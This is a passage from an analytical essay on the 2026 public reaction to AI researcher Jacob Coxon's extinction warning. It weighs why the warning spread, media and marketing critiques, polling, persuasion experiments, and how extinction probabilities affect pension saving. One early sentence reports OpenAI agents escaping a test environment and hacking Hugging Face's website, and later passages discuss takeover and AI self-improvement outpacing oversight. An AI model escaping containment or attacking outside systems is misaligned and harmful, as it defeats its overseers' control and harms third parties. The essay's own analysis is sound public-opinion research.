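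Other explanations rely on events earlier in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) repeats Forlini's suggestion that this gave the public a concrete example of AI going rogue when people were already worried about jobs and data centers. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground that had since dried out. This would explain why Leike and Sharma, who both resigned before the July incident, had less impact. It explains less well why the employees' letter, which responded to that incident, and Sam Altman's warnings, which came a few days before Coxon's, also had less impact.

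Skeptics argued that the publicity was coordinated. According to paddo, they found that the *Journal* published its story 18 minutes before the thread and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who took jobs at the labs and then chose when to go public. He says Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship the next year from a foundation that funds effective altruism. Goertzel took the amount from another group's reading of the foundation's filings and calls it "online gossip at this point".

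Even if all of this is accurate, it explains the first hour much better than the following two days. Organizations often give newspapers exclusives, and most of those stories get little attention. Lambert thinks Coxon probably did ask advocacy groups to share his posts. He considers this normal but thinks nobody involved expected such a response. Goertzel accepts that Coxon means what he says, and his evidence matters mainly because it suggests that Coxon was worried about AI before he saw the inside of a lab.

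Lambert also gives the oldest explanation, that frightening messages attract attention. A Fox News column from before the resignation contrasts two experts in one newspaper article, a leading AI scientist who had trouble sleeping and another who expected prosperity, and predicts that readers will remember the one who can't sleep. The triclosan experiments support this explanation, since alarming statements survived retelling better than reassuring ones. But Yudkowsky had been saying frightening things about AI for two decades, so while fear can explain why people shared Coxon's warning, it can't explain why they shared it so much more than the other warnings.

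These causes could also have worked together, and none of them would need to be large. Suppose each view of a post leads, through people sharing it, to *r* further views on average. If *r* is below 1, then

total views = starting views ÷ (1 − *r*)

A post that starts with 100,000 views reaches a total of 1 million if *r* = 0.9 and 10 million if *r* = 0.99. Making people 10% more likely to pass the post on therefore multiplies its total views by ten. A clearer message, a nervous public and a senior colleague's agreement could each have raised *r* a little.

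Luck probably mattered as well. In 2006 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues published an experiment in which about 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands on a website. Some participants were split into eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs rarely did badly. Nobody can repeat the events of September 2026 to see whether they would turn out the same way, so explanations of why Coxon succeeded where Sharma failed deserve some suspicion, especially when people thought of them only afterwards.

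### Who the news quotes

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, assuming that people who build the technology must know best. His example is the BBC program *Newsnight*, on which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

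Older studies support part of this complaint. In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute analyzed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published that year. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or research. A third of the people and organizations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The researchers studied coverage of AI in general, much of it positive, so their figures don't measure how often journalists challenge a warning about extinction.

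In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed thirty years of articles from *The New York Times*. They found that coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic since 1986, though worries about losing control of it had grown in the later years. This makes it hard to accuse the press of a long campaign of fear, at least up to 2016.

Some reporters pushed back in September 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* disputed Coxon's statement that no other human activity is as dangerous, citing a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal and the continued burning of fossil fuels. Axios reported critics' charge that AI companies exaggerate to push up their valuations, though it thought ignoring the insiders would be reckless. These challenges address Coxon's comparison and the industry's motives, but not the step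 from "AI is getting much better" to "everyone might die", which a viewer would most need help with. ABC News also called Coxon a former safety researcher, which gave him an expertise he had not claimed.

### The argument that warnings are advertising

Coxon wrote that his thread was "not a marketing stunt", but many people took it for one. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. AI companies need enormous sums, he argues, and investors will provide them only if they expect an extraordinarily powerful technology. Warning that AI could end civilization makes it sound that powerful. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He observes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023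 open letter that called for a pause.

In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) goes further and says the companies do this on purpose, to build hype, steer regulation and distract from the harm AI already does. Ball focuses more on status. He thinks the industry has long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that warnings of doom flatter these men as much as promises of utopia do.

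Serazio's argument is weakest where it infers value from danger. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, a system does not do what its owner wants, and nobody would choose to buy such a system. The Chernobyl disaster showed how powerful a nuclear reactor is, but it did not help anyone sell reactors. Investors may react differently from customers, since they can be drawn to the power and hope that someone else will deal with the danger. But the investment after 2023 also followed the success of ChatGPT, and it also went to companies whose leaders dismiss the danger. Nvidia, for example, has done extremely well from the boom under Jensen Huang, who ridicules estimates of the danger.

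One reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is that people give up jobs and money over these fears. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his OpenAI shares, which would presumably also benefit from hype, though not from the ban he suggested. His sacrifice is good evidence against Tenbarge's version of the argument, at least in his case, but not against Serazio's, which allows for complete sincerity.

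The warnings did not start with the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist in the Fox News column who had trouble sleeping, is a professor at the University of Montreal. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Ball mentions that book himself, even though he claims in his article that the industry imposed the story on everyone else. The labs' founders mostly learned the story from the same forums and books as their critics, though they have given it a much larger audience.

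Warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" that week, afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Critics answer that regulation might protect the leading companies, because they can afford lawyers and safety tests that small rivals cannot. This is plausible for a licensing system but much less so for a ban on building better models, which are what the leading companies' investors are paying for. Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Companies have other reasons to delay a stock market listing, but a delay would be a strange result if the warnings were meant as marketing.

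Private conversations would be a better test of whether the fear is mainly for show. If it is, people at the labs should sound calmer when no investor is listening, but Coxon reported the opposite. Axios found that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly "spooked" for months, although people who talk to reporters know they have an audience.

### Critics who think Coxon is sincere but wrong

Marcus and Lambert both defended Coxon personally but rejected the idea that AI is likely to kill everyone. Marcus objected to people who called Coxon an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. He accepts the thread as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but doubts that they know much about how the world works beyond their technical field. He says that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how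 that would lead to every human being dying, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is weakest where it tries to give one.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, and warnings often skip over the difference. But Marcus's demand is hard for his opponents to meet. If they describe a particular route to extinction, critics can call it improbable, as any detailed story is, and if they don't, he can say that they have no mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the real world is more like chess, where the better player nearly always wins, or war, where supplies, luck and numbers can matter more than cleverness.

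The title of Marcus's post also denies that AI *will* kill everyone by 2030, which is a stronger claim than Coxon's report that the people building it believe it *could*. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could agree with both statements.

Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He disagrees with Coxon and Hubinger mainly about self-improvement. They fear that AI will soon do most AI research and that progress will then become too fast to monitor. Lambert expects the gains to be real but much smaller, because companies still have to divide up limited computing power and because AI is far better at mathematics and programming than at tasks that need intuition. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is more than a skeptic might have expected, but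 a one-time doubling doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

He also thinks that life inside the labs distorts people's judgment, and describes their staff as working with "a religious energy". He admits that the staff have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would improve, and they see new models before the public does. But people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for a job in alignment at Anthropic, and once there they work with others who share that fear. The agreement of Hubinger, Marks and Benton with Coxon is therefore strong evidence that such fears are common at the company, but weaker evidence that the fears are correct, because the four did not reach their opinions independently.

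## What extinction warnings do to public opinion

The huge number of views on Jacob Coxon's resignation posts doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Someone can see a warning and forget it, or believe it and still care more about paying the rent. Surveys can measure whether people have heard of a risk, think it likely, worry about it and rank it above other problems, and the results differ greatly. In 2026, almost three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and about 6% of voters named AI as a top issue.

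### Hearing, believing, worrying and ranking

Pollsters seldom seem to ask whether people have heard that AI might cause extinction. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British polls, found that awareness of AI in general was rising but uneven. However, a person can use a chatbot every day without having heard the extinction argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" had remained extremely low, even after the 2023 statement signed by the heads of the leading labs. Searches are a poor measure of awareness, though, since people who heard the warning on the news had no need to look it up.

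Polls on whether AI will cause human extinction give different results depending on their wording. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the same public could also have given both results, since a person who gives extinction a 10% chance could reasonably call it both unlikely and a moderate risk.

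The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. Though this is a natural reading, worry and belief don't always go together. One person may be very concerned about a 1% chance that everyone dies, while another puts the chance at 30% but has stopped worrying because they think nothing can be done. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, switches from belief to fear instead, summarizing what people believe AI could do under a headline about terror.

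In the poll that produced the 73% figure, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The figure therefore also doesn't measure how many people accept the story of an AI that escapes its makers' control.

Far fewer people rank AI above other problems. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters put AI in their top two.

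| What people said | Share | When (2026) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% of voters | May–June | Jain |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | about two-thirds | September | The Express Tribune |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% of adults | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
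| AI is one of their top two issues | 6% of voters | May–June | Jain |

Jain's title attributes this to not caring, which goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, and most probably thought of things a government could fix soon, such as prices. Some may have expected extinction in several centuries, and others may have answered the question without much thought. Jain himself argues that the danger will stay theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Extinction can't change opinion this way because it would leave no voters, but a smaller disaster could.

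Polls about AI in general are even further from measuring fear of extinction. Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, though the size of the gap varied a good deal. When Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% chose that answer, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. In October an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. People can think AI is developing too fast because they worry about their jobs, their children's schooling or their electricity bills.

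### Whether opinion moved in September 2026

Four of Roser's five surveys finished before Coxon resigned, so his comparison mostly describes what Americans thought before that month's warnings. Measuring whether the warnings changed their views would require asking the same question before and after.

Quinnipiac has one. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The share who expected more good stayed at 34%. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is roughly

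1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,397 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,397) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2, though allowing for how pollsters weight their samples would widen that range slightly. A large jump is very unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to be less useful at work.

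Views on the pace of AI look equally steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. The two organizations offered different answer options (16% told Pew they weren't sure), so this comparison is weaker than Quinnipiac's.

YouGov found a larger shift in opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports its *Economist* poll of September 18–21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. YouGov's respondents sign up to answer surveys. Roser leaves out such opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. But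 a constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, so YouGov's result deserves some weight.

Much of the decline in public opinion of AI came earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% held this view in Quinnipiac's March poll, up 11 points from April 2025. According to Semafor, the share of adults telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in May 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who were angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October that views had worsened and more people thought AI was moving too fast, but Coxon can't be responsible for all of that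 change.

Over a longer period, worry about extinction rose among American liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share who were concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If the warnings alone had caused the rise and had affected everyone equally, concern should have risen in both groups. People may be taking their view partly from their party, since a Republican administration has strongly backed fast AI development. The Rutgers surveys fit this explanation, because in late 2024, before that administration took office, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest.

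Americans' general opinion of AI therefore got worse over about 18 months, with no visible sudden change in September. Fear of extinction may have risen that month, but showing this would require answers to an identical question from August and October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) is a start toward a better test because the center asked random samples the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July, though a third round would help.

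### What people think after reading a warning

Polls can't separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events in the same months, such as layoffs and arguments over data centers. Researchers can isolate the warning's effect by running experiments in which they choose at random who reads it.

The largest experiments come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI's catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would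 differ in topic but not in style. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024.

Participants rated how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with reading nothing, the catastrophic headlines raised this rating by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about as much if one reader in four raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which could easily be chance given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level.

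Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing immediate harm, and they thought a catastrophe was less likely. Reading five headlines made a catastrophe seem a little less remote. The researchers also noticed a flaw in the "capability" question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI *could* kill everyone might give the same answer as someone who thinks it *will*, so the later experiments asked separately about likelihood and impact.

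A longer text may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. One excerpt compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as losing control of AI, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The packet changed their views substantially and also led them to use more human terms when they wrote about a chatbot.

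The doomsday packet was a side test to check that one sitting could change people's views. The main experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, either with humanlike language (how models "think and make the decisions they do") or without it ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A magazine's claim that the paperclip maximizer "decides" to collect paperclips may therefore mislead readers about the thought experiment without making them noticeably more afraid of AI. An article's argument seems to affect readers' opinions much more than its wording does, at least immediately after they read it.

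The excerpts behind the doomsday result covered major social harms as well as catastrophes, so it is unclear which part changed people's minds. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. The remaining participants had therefore read closely, unlike most people who scroll past a warning on a phone.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience could also ask questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would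 cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

After the event, 29 of the 89 people gave a higher estimate, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis treated each range as its midpoint. So the median could rise from 50% only by jumping to 70% or higher, even if just a few people changed their answers.

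This audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. People who found the book's title ridiculous probably didn't attend.

People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The 15 who had heard only a little about it raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered them. The average estimate among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answers. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs.

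It could also mean that people who have just listened to one confident speaker for an hour tend to repeat what he said. The survey had no control group, and its co-author was the speaker the audience had come to hear. Newcomers have the least settled opinions, so a good talk by a skeptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because they were unimpressed and left. The result is reasonable evidence only that a live event can shift a willing audience by a few points on the same evening.

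### From concern to action

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation. They think the extinction risk is real but doubt that talking about it is the best way to get people to act.

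In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

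Among the themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the low scores of these particular extinction messages are unlikely to be due to chance. But every answer adds one point to one message and takes one away from another, so the scores average out at about zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six would motivate people to act. The test therefore shows that the jobs messages did better than the extinction messages, but it doesn't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction messages are "ineffective". Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a subject, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental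 health theme.

The sponsors had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, but they did have a theory to confirm, because a survey they ran that June had already led them toward jobs and relationships. They surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

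Worry alone doesn't explain why the jobs messages did better, because about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more readily to dangers they can connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them.

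The paper also predicted that extinction warnings would struggle to get attention, but within a year Coxon had shown that such a warning could get an enormous amount. Its prediction about action has held up better so far. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. But agreeing with a pollster is much easier than calling a senator or changing one's vote.

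### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions think extinction warnings do damage by drawing attention away from these problems. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023. They argued that policy should rest on sound research into actual harms, and that too much AI research comes from companies or depends on their money. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also quotes a *Washington Post* article that dismissed the risk as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

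The argument is that attention, money and legislative time are limited, and extinction takes a larger share of them than a biased hiring program does because it is more gripping. AI companies then benefit, because a danger years away doesn't require them to change the products they sell today.

Limited attention alone doesn't show that extinction warnings distract people from AI bias. Thinking about extinction might take time away from football or tax policy instead. A frightening story about AI might also make people more interested in its other problems. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between individuals and institutions.

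Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that catastrophic headlines distracted individuals from AI's immediate harms. In their first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI's ability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where readers of the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after correction (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

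However, participants rated each danger separately and could give both a 10. The distraction argument is about what people neglect when they can't attend to everything, so a ranking or a choice between two petitions would test it more directly. The first two experiments included rankings and a petition, but the published argument is based on the ratings. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

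Pew's October survey gives some further support. About a month after the most widely seen extinction warning so far, the AI worries that had risen sharply were about schools and the environment. Bonk (2026), in *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds*, adds that people were especially wary of what AI would do to news and human relationships. These nearer concerns might have grown more without Coxon, but he clearly didn't displace them.

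Hoes and Gilardi did not test newspapers, foundations or legislatures, where space and money are more tightly limited. A front page has room for only one lead story, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities. The evidence on these institutions comes mostly from what happened after extinction warnings first became major news in the spring of 2023.

American policymakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better supports the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects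 related to catastrophe and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the other harms. This may well be true, but a critic could reasonably answer that those harms get less attention from heads of government when they are left to such bodies.

Funding for some leading critics went up. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Grants often take months to arrange, so some of this money may have been planned before the warnings.

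There is less evidence about the media. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before it, so public interest at least didn't collapse. But ChatGPT was raising interest in nearly everything connected with AI. The same problem affects the figures on laws and grants. They show that attention to present harms grew, but according to the distraction argument, it would have grown more if people had talked less about extinction. Nobody can observe that directly, and funding for work on extinction could have grown faster than funding for work on present harms.

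Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, once made the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the groups working on present harms and on catastrophic risks had often helped each other in policy debates, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. I think the evidence supports his later view for individuals and for American policy up to about 2024. There is much less evidence about newsrooms, and none covering the autumn of 2026, when politicians in both parties began to talk about extinction.

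### How long the effects last, and where

Each of these experiments measured opinion within minutes or hours of the warning. None measured the same people's opinions again a week or a year later, so the effects could fade or build up with repetition. Hou and colleagues suggest that the effects of humanlike language, which people encounter every day, could build up. Research on political advertising gives some reason to expect fading. In 2006 Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomly varied where and when a Texas governor's campaign commercials ran on television. The commercials raised his support considerably, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. The effect of an extinction warning might last longer, though, because voters constantly hear from the other side during an election, while someone who hears for the first time that AI might kill everyone may not hear a reply for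 months.

These experiments also included only people living in the United States and Britain. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues covered France, Germany and Poland too, but it measured existing opinions rather than the effect of a warning, and GovAI cautions against applying American and British findings elsewhere. The effect of a warning may depend on how much people trust the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An insider's warning might persuade more people in a country where those companies have a better reputation, or it might have less effect because people there assume that someone responsible is dealing with the problem.

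## How a probability of catastrophe bears on a personal decision

Some people who believe an extinction warning go on to ask what it should change in their own lives. The headline on a September 2026 column, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), continued with "should I invest in a pension?" People who answer no usually reason roughly like this:

1. AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon.
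2. The benefit of this choice would come later than that.
3. So the choice isn't worth making.

A probability of catastrophe can bear on whether to save for a pension, study for a degree or have a child. Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "more than 50% that we don't have a decade".

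Many people who worry about AI put the chance much lower. For them the first premise is false as stated, because a 10% chance can be alarming without being likely. They may also be thinking of an outcome that people would survive, in which case a pension could still be useful. The second premise is true of pensions, only partly true of university, which many students enjoy while they are there, and mostly false of children, since family life begins at once.

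The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because a 40% chance of a large benefit can be worth more than a small benefit that is certain. And if everyone dies in 2030 whether they saved or spent, those who saved lose only what the money would have bought before then.

### From one probability to a yearly risk

A pension decision depends on the danger in every year until retirement, so it helps to convert a figure such as "10% by 2030" into a *hazard rate*. This is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, then

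P(surviving *T* years) = (1 − *h*)ᵀ

The period from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years. A 10% chance of extinction over that time implies a constant annual hazard rate *h* of about 2.4%, since (1 − *h*)⁴·³ = 0.9.

A constant hazard rate has the same effect as impatience. Economists value a future benefit *B* by shrinking it at a yearly discount rate *r*. If people receive the benefit only if they are still alive, its value today is

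*B* × ((1 − *h*) / (1 + *r*))ᵀ ≈ *B* / (1 + *r* + *h*)ᵀ

so the hazard rate simply adds to the discount rate. Someone who discounts the future at 4% and fears extinction at 2.4% a year should plan roughly like someone who discounts at 6.5% and has no such fear. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, treat extinction risk in the same way.

But a probability for 2030 doesn't determine the risk in later years. If each new generation of AI is as dangerous as the last, and the 2.4% annual rate continues for 30 years, humanity has about a 48% chance of surviving them. If the danger instead comes when somebody first builds a superintelligence, and people who survive that are safe, the 30-year chance of survival is 90%. So two people who agree about 2030 can still have good reason to save very different amounts.

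### The pension calculation

If $10,000 grows at 4% a year after inflation, it becomes about $32,400 in 30 years. Its expected value is that amount multiplied by the chance that anyone is alive to spend it.

| Chance of extinction | Danger after that | Chance of surviving 30 years | Expected value of $10,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | $32,400 |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | none | 90% | $29,200 |
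| 10% by the end of 2030 | same yearly rate | 48% | $15,600 |
| 10% within ten years | same yearly rate | 73% | $23,600 |
| 60% within ten years | none | 40% | $13,000 |
| 60% within ten years | same yearly rate | 6% | $2,100 |

Evan Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within a decade, so the fourth row is closer to it than the two rows above. The expected value is less than the $10,000 saved only in the last row. Annual growth of 4% offsets any constant hazard rate below about 3.8% a year, and even a chance of extinction above 50% doesn't necessarily reduce the expected value below the amount saved if the danger then passes.

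For comparison, an American man of 35 has very roughly a one-in-six chance of dying before he turns 65, but hardly anyone thinks this makes his pension pointless.

Expected dollars aren't quite what a saver should care about, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose that each doubling of someone's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, that retirement lasts as long as working life, and that they will have nothing to live on but savings. If *S* is the chance of surviving to retirement, the best share of income to save is

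share saved = *S* / (1 + *S*)

With no risk of extinction, this person saves half. At a 90% chance of survival, the share falls only to 47%. It falls to 32% at a 48% chance and to 6% at a 6% chance. The assumptions are crude, but under them the share falls gradually as survival becomes less likely, with no threshold where saving suddenly becomes pointless.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule. Readers estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Applied to extinction alone, the rule cuts saving a little too much. At a 48% chance of survival, it would reduce this person's saving from 50% of income to 24%, whereas the formula gives 32%, because each dollar is worth more in old age when the person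 has fewer of them. A more cautious person would cut back even less. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that attitudes to risk matter just as much for society, whose acceptable level of extinction risk is "extremely sensitive" to them.

### Futures in which people survive

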